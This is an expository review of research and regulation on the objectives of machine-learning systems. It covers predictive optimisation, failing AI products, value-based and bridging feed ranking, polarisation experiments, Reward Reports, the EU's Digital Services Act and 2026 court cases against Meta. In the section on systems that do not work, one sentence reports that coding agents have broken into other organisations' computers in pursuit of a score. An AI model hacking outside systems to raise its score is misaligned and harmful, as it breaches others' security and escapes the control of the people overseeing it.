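*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to *predictive optimisation* as a whole, defining it as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a court might detain defendants because a model predicts that they will commit another crime.

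Their first objection is that a good prediction may not show which action would help. One student may be likely to drop out because of poor marks and another because they plan to move to a different city, but tutoring would help only the first. The other objections are that the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, the training data come from different people than those being assessed, social outcomes are hard to predict, errors fall more heavily on some groups, appeals are inadequate, and people game the inputs.

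Better engineering cannot fully remove the unequal errors. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of 100 people, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second will default. In each group, the bank's model flags 80 per cent of the defaulters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags are defaulters. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20 per cent of the 50 who would have repaid. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5 per cent of the 80 who would have repaid. People who would have repaid are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, even though the model is equally reliable for both groups by the other two measures.

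Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation, and studied eight important ones. They report at least partial evidence of all seven problems in every case. They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless the developer can answer these objections, and they supply 27 questions to ask. For COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, they found concrete evidence of six problems, but for a life-insurance score the evidence for all seven is only partial, which can mean that it comes from a study of a similar system or from their own reasoning.

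Many of the cases in the table fall outside their definition. Predictive policing is used to choose places rather than people, and the Dutch welfare models were trained on investigators' past findings, not on later events. The health-cost score fits the definition well. The objection about interventions applies even to the improved version of that score, because a forecast of illness does not show whom a nurse could help. The liver score also predicts individual futures, but it partly avoids that objection by comparing expected survival with and without a transplant.

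Wang and colleagues also describe a proposal to allocate kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant. People whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have weakened people's incentive to look after their kidneys. That was one reason the proposal failed.

Defenders of prediction reply that a forecast is enough for some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues accept this reasoning but say they have found no real policy problem like it. Where places are scarce, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or allocation by simple categories such as age and occupation. A lottery would suit university admissions better than bail, where people expect similar cases to be treated the same.

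### Systems that do not work

Anyone who blames a failure on a wrong objective or an owner's interests assumes that the system pursues its objective well. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers worry too much about wrong objectives and too little about products that fail at their basic task. They sort failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear after release, and false claims about what a product can do.

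In one example, a testing company used voice recognition in 2015 to look for people who had sat English exams on behalf of visa applicants in the UK. It labelled 97 per cent of tests suspicious. The government lacked the expertise to check the results but began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions, and 3,600 won.

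Epic, an American health-technology company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wang and colleagues report that the company claimed an accuracy score of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before an outside study measured its score at 0.63. The hospitals needed it to predict sepsis more accurately, so giving it a different objective would not have helped them.

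This account fits Amazon's hiring tool and probably Rotterdam's model, which was only 50 per cent better than random selection. Correcting a system's objective does not help if nobody can measure the right one. Raji and colleagues, for example, call many predictive policing tools "practically impossible" because accurate data on where crimes happen do not exist.

An organisation may still want a tool that does not work. Journalists who tested one video-interview product found that adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised a candidate's score. Narayanan suspects that many employers do not care whether such tools are accurate, because screening saves money, gives them some legal protection and hides the fact that nobody knows how to pick the best applicant. If he is right, the tool serves its buyer even when it fails applicants, as one would expect from Kasy's account.

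The objection is much weaker for the other cases, since Facebook's formula did increase interactions and the health-cost score predicted spending accurately. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI extremely premature, because those fears assume that developers can get a system to pursue any clearly stated objective. Coding agents have since become capable enough to break into other organisations' computers in pursuit of a score, so incompetence hardly explains their failure to do the task.

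### What a list of failures leaves out

How researchers choose their cases partly determines which account looks right. Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 incidents and kept 283 in which a technical failure had caused the harm, so their collection could not show how often systems work. The table has the opposite bias, because it includes only systems that did well on their own objective and for which there was separate evidence of a loss. That excludes most of the products that simply fail. It is also unsurprising, given this selection, that the usual metric looked good and that finding the loss required other data.

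A list of failures also cannot show which features are dangerous, because it leaves out the systems that did not fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems cause serious harm, and 45 of those 50 use an easily measured proxy. The list of 50 failures would be the same whether 900 or 500 of the 1,000 systems use such a proxy. If 900 do, the rate of harm is 5 per cent among systems with such a proxy (45 in 900) and 5 per cent among those without (5 in 100). If 500 do, the rates are 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

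Nobody has counted all the systems in use, so the failure rate is unknown. Which cases are known also depends on luck and access, including leaks, lawsuits and cooperative hospitals. Many failures have probably gone unnoticed, but few people investigate a system that works. The cases also differ in scale. Tools like the health-cost score rate about 200 million people a year, while Amazon's hiring tool may never have kept anyone from getting a job.

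### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening is an example of stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot cancers.

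The researchers chose *interval cancers* as their main outcome, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The number of cancers found at screening would have been the easiest measure, but screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, so a higher count is not always better for patients.

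There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a reduction of 12 per cent. Chance could explain the difference, since the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and narrowly did. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

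The result for *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening finds, looks more impressive:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Together with the interval rates, these percentages imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with about 262 and 93 without. If AI had found 338 cancers but left the number of interval cancers at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which could be harmless.

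The software in the trial looked for existing disease rather than predicting a patient's future, so the trial does not refute Wang and colleagues. The trial also had advantages that most organisations in the table lacked. Patients and doctors agree that missing a dangerous cancer is bad, and a missed cancer often becomes apparent within two years. Interval cancers are still a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to compare.

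## Attempts to put values into the objective

Obermeyer's team could improve the health-cost score by changing its label because the hospital's records already contained a measure of illness. Social media companies rarely have a ready-made measure of what their users or society value, so their engineers have to build one.

### One value at a time

*What are you optimizing for?*, by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, describes how large companies usually build values into recommender systems. Designers notice a problem, such as misleading headlines, and define it. They pay people to label examples, then train a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, to imitate the labels. Finally, they adjust the recommender by adding the classifier's output to the training objective, preferring new versions that reduce the measured problem, or moving individual posts up or down.

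Yahoo and Facebook first tried to detect clickbait from behaviour, such as how long people stayed on a page after clicking. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained classifiers on labelled examples, which worked better. Companies have also promoted things they want more of. Spotify, for example, called a playlist fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity.

This approach has solved some problems, but each new classifier can take months or years to build. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect people like themselves. And a fix for one problem can cause another. For example, switching the objective from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

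### Inferring value from a trusted signal

Another approach still uses behaviour but estimates how much each action reveals about what users value. Direct answers, such as those from YouTube's satisfaction surveys, are much scarcer than clicks. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses a rare but trusted signal, called an *anchor*, to interpret the common ones. The researchers tested the method on millions of Twitter users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that users who pressed it almost never valued the tweet.

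Let *V* be 1 if the user values a tweet and 0 if not, and let *A* be 1 if the user presses the button. The aim is to rank tweets by the probability that *V* is 1, given everything the user does. In a simplified version, a user never presses the button on a tweet they value, and is equally likely to press it on any other tweet. For an action *B*, such as a reply, the rules of probability then give

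P(V = 0 | B) = P(V = 0) × P(A = 1 | B) / P(A = 1)

The table applies this to invented figures, assuming that users value half of all tweets.

| Tweets that the user | Share marked "See less often" | Estimated chance that the user values the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | 1.0% | 50% |
| Clicks on | 0.9% | 55% |
| Replies to | 0.6% | 70% |
| Retweets | 0.1% | 95% |

Changing the assumption that users value half of all tweets would alter the estimates but not their order. The full method also allows for links between actions, since a user may have to click on a tweet before replying to it. On Twitter's data it produced the same order as the table, with retweets as the strongest evidence of value, then replies, then clicks. Epstein and colleagues' later study of X supports part of this order, because people's reposts matched their stated values much better than their replies did.

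In the full method, the researchers estimated how people behave with tweets they value by comparing randomly chosen recommendations with ones an algorithm had picked, which they assumed were more valuable. They warn that if the algorithm was built to attract clicks, people may click on its choices for reasons other than valuing them. Someone who scrolls through tempting posts and regrets it an hour later may also never press the button used as the anchor, so the model would overestimate how much they value such posts.

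### Ranking posts by nineteen values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users state their values directly. Their method uses the same 19 basic values from Schwartz's scheme as the study of X's feed. The language model GPT-4o reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, where a negative weight means "show me less of this". For weights *wₖ* and value scores *vᵢₖ*, post *i* receives

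score(i) = Σₖ wₖ · vᵢₖ

The posts with the highest totals go to the top, and tied posts stay in the platform's order. A user might want to see a lot about caring, something about achievement and as little as possible about power.

| Invented post | Caring (weight 1) | Achievement (weight 0.5) | Power (weight −1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick family | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
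| A colleague wins a prize | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A politician boasts of crushing a rival | 0 | 4 | 6 | −4 |

The formula resembles the one for engagement-based ranking, but it adds up expressions of values instead of predicted actions.

The researchers tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by a value from X's usual feed. In the first experiment, 141 American users of X completed a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 89.7 per cent for caring and 47.1 per cent for respect for others' feelings.

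In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed 72.6 per cent of the time if they had moved one slider, but 61.5 per cent if they had moved more than one. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the weights correlated moderately with the values they had reported in the questionnaire.

The researchers compared the order of posts in these 47 people's feeds with X's order using Kendall's rank correlation:

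τ = (pairs of posts in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average was 0.06, so X's ranking and the user's agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs, barely more than the 50 per cent expected from a random order. A post's position in X's ranking was therefore almost unrelated to how well it fit the values a user asked for. But X had already selected all the posts, so the figure does not measure how well that selection served users. The experiments also took place in a single session and measured whether people recognised their feeds, but not whether they would keep them.

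Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offer users a much longer list of values. They collected 145 values from six earlier lists, three of them specific to social media or recommender systems. They dropped 34 that a model could not judge from a single post, then merged those that tended to occur together, which left 78. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full set could express what they wanted more precisely than those with a single list. Offering more values may have a drawback, though, since Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that people had more trouble recognising the effect of their choices once they had adjusted several values.

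The team selecting Alexandria's values had to drop "diversity of content" because the system scores posts individually, and diversity is a property of a whole feed. A feed could therefore do well on all 78 values and still be highly repetitive.

### The classifier as a new proxy

A model's score for a value such as caring is itself a proxy, which a ranking algorithm then optimises. When Kolluri and colleagues checked 12 of their classifiers against human ratings, the classifiers correctly identified whether a value was present 81.2 per cent of the time. For Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' 19 values, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the mean human rating by an average of 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the mean of the other raters by 1.07 points. By this standard, the model is about as good as a person. But an algorithm that picks the top 20 posts from more than 200 also selects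 for posts that the model has scored too highly, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

Publishers had no reason to write for these classifiers, because only the participants' feeds used them. If a platform adopted one, an advertiser could add a touching story about a sick child to every post, much as political parties adapted to Facebook's formula. The experiments cannot show how long the scores would stay accurate after that. One advantage of a values classifier over engagement is that people can read the definition of caring and argue about whether a post fits it.

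### Experiments on partisan hostility

Other researchers have tested whether changing what a feed promotes affects people's attitudes. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of American X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including support for political violence, hostility to the other party and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them, about a tenth of what participants saw.

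In an experiment with 727 people, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In another with 529 people, it added more flagged posts. After a week, people who saw fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The plausible ranges are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes had opposite effects in two separate experiments. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Seeing fewer flagged posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

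The extension did not delete any posts. In *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* (Northeastern Global News), Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, attributed this to concerns about censorship. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A longer experiment on the social network Bluesky compared whole algorithms. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. An engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed demoted toxic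 posts and people who post extremely often. It exposed users to less toxic content and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. The figures may not apply to Facebook or X, because the researchers built their own engagement algorithm to resemble those of the major platforms and Bluesky's users lean left.

### Approval from both sides

*Bridging-based ranking* promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90 per cent of one party's supporters and 10 per cent of the other's approve of a post attacking a politician, while 45 per cent of each approve of an article about a new bus route. If the parties are equally large, the attack has the higher average approval, at 50 per cent to the article's 45. A simple bridging rule could instead score each post by the lower of its two approval rates. The bus article would then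 rank first, with 45 per cent to the attack's 10.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, tested five versions of this idea. The algorithm closest to the bus example, Diverse Approval, replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging. Two others favoured posts with qualities thought to bridge divides, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A fourth promoted posts that defied political stereotypes, and a fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics.

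All five algorithms appeared to reduce polarisation, but only two had statistically significant effects when the team considered each one separately. The one that promoted bridging qualities and demoted hostility reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. Diverse Approval had no significant effect, so the experiment gives only weak support for bridging in the strict sense. The differences between the algorithms could also be due to chance.

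Participants became warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own. They also trusted people in general slightly more. Well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. The team had planned to test ten outcomes, so one result that narrowly passes the usual significance threshold would not be strong evidence alone. Piccardi and colleagues' results make the effect on polarisation more credible, but they cover only feelings about the opposing party, and the challenge's index also included feelings about people's own party.

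*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, argues that small effects can still matter. One-off exercises, such as a conversation with an opponent, reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off. A platform, by contrast, can keep a new algorithm running for everyone. Some of the team are now building feeds that Bluesky users will be able to choose.

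### Lost users and the choice of values

A platform may reject a better feed if people use it less. An early version of Piccardi and colleagues' study found no significant change in engagement. The version published in *Science* in 2025 reports, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, that people who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they engaged with a slightly larger share of what they saw. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge increased time on X, and its team does not know why.

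The overall decline in users' positive experiences came mainly from the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The algorithm that promoted bridging qualities and demoted hostility did not make experiences significantly worse, so it had the best combination of results in the experiment. Where a better feed does threaten profits, companies may need outside pressure to adopt it. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that researchers who ran another experiment with alternative feeds suggest regulation for this reason.

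Giving users control could also create echo chambers, as Milli and colleagues' results with a stated-preference timeline suggested. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can push any value above or below what is common in the population, and promoting some posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Both remedies override some of what the user asked for, so somebody has to decide how much is justified.

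The same question arises when researchers choose the values. Most people would agree that a feed should not promote political violence, but opposition to bipartisanship is harder to classify, since someone may have good reasons to reject a particular compromise. Piccardi and colleagues reduced the risk of flagging such reasonable disagreement by requiring a post to express at least four of the eight attitudes. They still chose the list, however, and a government could use the same technique to promote obedience.

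### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that both preferences and written principles are too thin to represent what people care about. A preference ranking records that someone puts their career before their relationships, but not whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. It also treats an addiction the same way as a considered choice. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under bad conditions, but deciding which conditions are bad already requires a view of what is good for people.

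Written principles, such as those AI companies give their chatbots, can express reasons but leave too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. Adding "be safe" after something goes wrong may cause new conflicts that nobody can predict.

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value* as an alternative. These models restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. A model might require, for example, that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, or that people can justify it to one another. It would also record how values relate, so that a system could recognise when respect for someone is a reason both to be honest with them and to be tactful.

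In one method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview covers what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree about that, whereas a survey of preferences would probably split them into two camps and a request for principles might produce slogans. But agreement on tone does not settle the girl's decision, or what a law or a clinic should do.

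Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The restrictions are also open to dispute. Their paper suggests, for example, that a model might exclude acquiring wealth because it is only a means to an end, but Schwartz's 19 values include control of material resources. A recommender would also need to detect these richer values in millions of posts, so it would depend on classifiers with the same weaknesses as the existing ones.

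The paper also argues that institutions have to change along with software. The recommender treats a user's wish for meaningful connection as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and the stock market measures it as quarterly revenue. Even if the recommender had a better model of friendship, investors would still judge the company by its revenue.

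## Documentation, participation, audits and liability

Engineers can build a feed that promotes civil posts, but a company has to choose to run it. Some researchers have therefore turned from objectives to the institutions around them, asking who sets an objective, who can inspect it and who is liable when it causes harm. In 2026, American juries and the European Commission also began to rule on the design of social media feeds. Most of these efforts have documented objectives or limited their effects, and few have changed the objectives themselves.

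### Objectives as political choices

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) cites dangers from self-driving cars, economic losses from welfare systems, and discrimination by systems that use biometric or social media data. It argues that deciding to capture a problem in a model and an objective is political, because it settles whose concerns count, and that mathematics alone cannot justify the result.

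"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" compares three common approaches to AI safety with three answers to an old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. The first answer is that there is an exact number and we don't know it. Researchers who try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour reason similarly, but behaviour can be hard to observe without invading privacy. The second is that no description fully captures the world. This supports refusing some systems outright, as critics of facial recognition do, but leaves open what to build instead. The third is that a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one. Developers who adopt a standard definition of fairness take this approach, but they still have to deal with people who use the word differently.

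Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better, nor are they equal, but the choice matters a great deal. Amsterdam arguably faced one when choosing between caseworkers and a model, because the two wrongly flagged different groups and the city could not determine from more data which errors to accept.

Dobbe and colleagues propose giving people ways to object while developers define the problem, choose what the model represents, set its criteria and put it to use. Once a system is running, people need *exit*, the ability to leave, and *voice*, the ability to raise concerns and get a response. Voice matters more for a welfare applicant, who cannot take the application to another city, than for someone who can cancel a film recommender they dislike. If people still disagree, Dobbe and colleagues want developers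 to keep open the option of not building the system.

Participatory design, which began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, involves affected people in the design work. Its pioneers expected conflict and thought designers should show what each alternative would mean for the people involved. Dobbe and colleagues note concerns that organisations increasingly adopt the methods without the substance. In Amsterdam, the council of benefit recipients changed the fraud model's inputs but not its objective. A channel for dissent needs some power to change decisions, and *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* calls for democratic oversight without specifying who would have the final say.

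### Reward Reports

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that developers would update for as long as a system is in use. Their motivating cases include predictive policing and navigation apps that sent drivers through the Californian town of Los Gatos and clogged its streets. Developers already had standard forms for describing datasets and models, and an earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), had suggested adding a form for the optimisation problem.

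A Reward Report has six sections, covering basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the institutions and people involved, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. It separates *performance metrics*, which the system optimises or its designers use to tune it, from *oversight metrics*, which people watch without optimising them. It also describes three kinds of feedback:

- *Control feedback*: the system reacts to what it observes, as a chatbot does when it answers a message.
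- *Behaviour feedback*: developers or the training process change the system in response to results, such as users' ratings.
- *Exogenous feedback*: the world outside the system's specification changes in response to it, as when publishers start writing for a ranking formula.

The last section contains a changelog, which lists each revision with its date and the reason for it. The section also sets out how often people should review the system and which events should prompt an extra review.

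One sample report covers a hypothetical traffic controller at a motorway exit near Oakland. The controller suggests speeds and lanes to connected cars in order to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at time *t* is

r(t) = 25 − |25 − v(t)| − 0.1 Σᵢ max(1 − hᵢ(t), 0)

Here *v(t)* is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the desired speed, and *hᵢ(t)* is the gap in seconds between connected car *i* and the vehicle in front. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one car follows at 0.6 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.04 = 19.96. An extra metre per second therefore adds as much to the reward as 25 such cars widening their gaps to one second. An official who reads the formula can question that balance.

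The sample changelog shows how a side effect might come to light.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Developers draft the report after testing in simulation |
| January 2021 | The controller goes live, and the state transport department agrees to meet two cities every six weeks |
| February 2021 | Performance falls short of the simulation, so developers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres |
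| April 2021 | Officials find that the controller disrupts diesel vehicles and add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics |
| May 2021 | Officials note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit |
| June 2021 | Residents nearby complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and officials set up a task force |

In this invented case, everyone cooperates, and the log lets officials trace noise in a neighbouring city back to the controller. Yet the reward formula has still not changed by June.

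The reports on real systems are also mainly records. MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota, ranked films only by predicted user rating until version 4.0 added popularity to the formula. Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed that change from a published history, so their report did not cause it. Their report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, is more critical. Users reacted positively to only about 4 per cent of the largest version's replies, so their votes may reflect only unusually good or bad replies. Meta had also not published how often it would retrain the chatbot. A company does not have to fill the gaps that a Reward Report exposes.

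### Incident databases

Aviation authorities keep records of accidents and near misses so that designers and pilots can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, applies the same idea to AI. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group the ones about the same event. The database includes entries on Amazon's hiring tool and PredPol's policing software.

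The database's format suits a car crash better than a proxy failure, which often has no date and no obvious victim. A patient who misses out on a care programme may never learn that an algorithm scored them, and the health-cost score became a known incident only after researchers compared its predictions with medical records. News reports also rarely give a system's exact objective. A developer can learn from the database that hiring tools have discriminated before, but someone with inside access usually has to work out which label or weight caused the problem.

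### Social welfare as a design principle

Rosenfeld and Xu want to change what researchers optimise. They argue that machine learning in social settings always allocates something scarce, such as loans, jobs or school places, and that researchers should judge it by how much it benefits the people affected.

They describe a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass an exam with extra help. Maximising the number of successes ignores how much each student would gain from passing and whether those selected would take part. In an invented version, the school has one place and two candidates, Ana and Ben. Help has a 90 per cent chance of working for Ana and a 60 per cent chance for Ben. Passing is worth 1 to Ana, who has a job offer either way, and 2 to Ben, whose apprenticeship depends on it.

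A model that maximises successes picks Ana, while one that maximises expected benefit picks Ben, because his expected benefit (0.6 × 2 = 1.2) is higher than hers (0.9). But if there is an even chance that Ben will decline and leave the place empty, his expected benefit falls to 0.6 and Ana is the better choice. The school could also give more weight to the benefits of disadvantaged students.

In Rosenfeld and Xu's proposal, a "social planner" sets these weights. The planner may be a real body or an imaginary one that stands for society's preferences. This makes the value judgement visible, but Ana and Ben would still need a way to contest it. The proposal goes further than Reward Reports towards changing objectives, but it is still a research agenda.

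### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services each year, including risks to children, elections and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and pay for an independent audit. They must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer a feed that is not based on profiling.

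The Act does not prescribe an objective, so a platform may rank by engagement if it deals with the resulting risks. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

The Commission's first findings on addictive design concerned features around the feed. In February 2026 it found that TikTok's infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram, according to Eunews (2026). These findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest the evidence or offer changes before a final decision.

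In November the Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its "For You" feed might draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about depression or body image, and that its safeguards did not work, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok rejected this too. A Commission official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report, said it was the first time the Commission had directly addressed engagement-based recommendation. The official wanted TikTok to give more weight to explicit signals, such as the "not interested" button, than to engagement.

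That would change an objective, and Shirali's model of users who try to retrain their feeds suggests that such a button could help. The Act's existing right to a non-personalised feed has done little. Another official told mitk.am that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose it. Engagement ranking therefore still applies to nearly everyone.

By November, the Commission had accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules but had not fined it. One of those cases ended when TikTok agreed to make its advertising more transparent. In September, 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts were getting results faster. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had reached its preliminary conclusions on Meta in two years, while the American case had taken three.

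### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. American plaintiffs have therefore sued over the design of the platforms, including infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications.

In the first such case to reach a Los Angeles jury, a 20-year-old woman said that using YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9 had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed and operated their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Jurors assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30 per cent to YouTube ($1.8 million).

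Both companies denied that social media had caused the woman's problems and pointed to her family history, learning disabilities, and difficulties at home and school. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But one former therapist testified that social media was closely tied to her sense of self and could "make or break her mood". MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta is appealing.

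The jury awarded damages but did not order a redesign. The $4.2 million is trivial for a company of Meta's size, but thousands of similar cases are pending. If Meta lost 3,000 of them at $4.2 million each, it would owe $12.6 billion, roughly the largest fine it could face under the Digital Services Act. Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles case in October, leaving Snapchat's owner as the only company expected to go to trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

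The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people. In a second phase, without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered whether the platforms were a *public nuisance*, a legal category that traditionally covers harms such as polluted rivers. In August he ruled that they were. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report that the judge ordered further payments and five years of safety measures, including restrictions on notifications and on chatbots' conversations with children. Users under 18 would be limited to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta said it would appeal.

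Biedscheid repeatedly cited Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech as reasons he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). His order would reduce the time teenagers spend on the feed without changing what the feed optimises.

### Meta's settlement with the states

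A larger trial opened in Oakland in August 2026, in which 29 states accused Meta of deliberately designing features to addict children and of hiding the harm. Some projections put Meta's possible liability above $1 trillion (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*). The trial ended on 26 August, while the head of Instagram was still giving evidence. Meta agreed to settle with 47 states for $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Spread over ten years, the settlement comes to less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

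A law scholar's analysis, DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*, sets out the main changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling
- the option of a feed without algorithmic ranking
- the option to turn off autoplay
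- hidden "like" counts by default

Meta denied wrongdoing, and the agreement still needed the judge's approval when the parties announced it. The daily limit and the overnight block are the strongest terms because they apply unless a parent intervenes. Teenagers get the feed without ranking only if they choose it, and TikTok's experience in Europe suggests that few will. None of these terms changes the objective of the default feed, so Meta could still rank posts by predicted engagement during the two hours a teenager is allowed.

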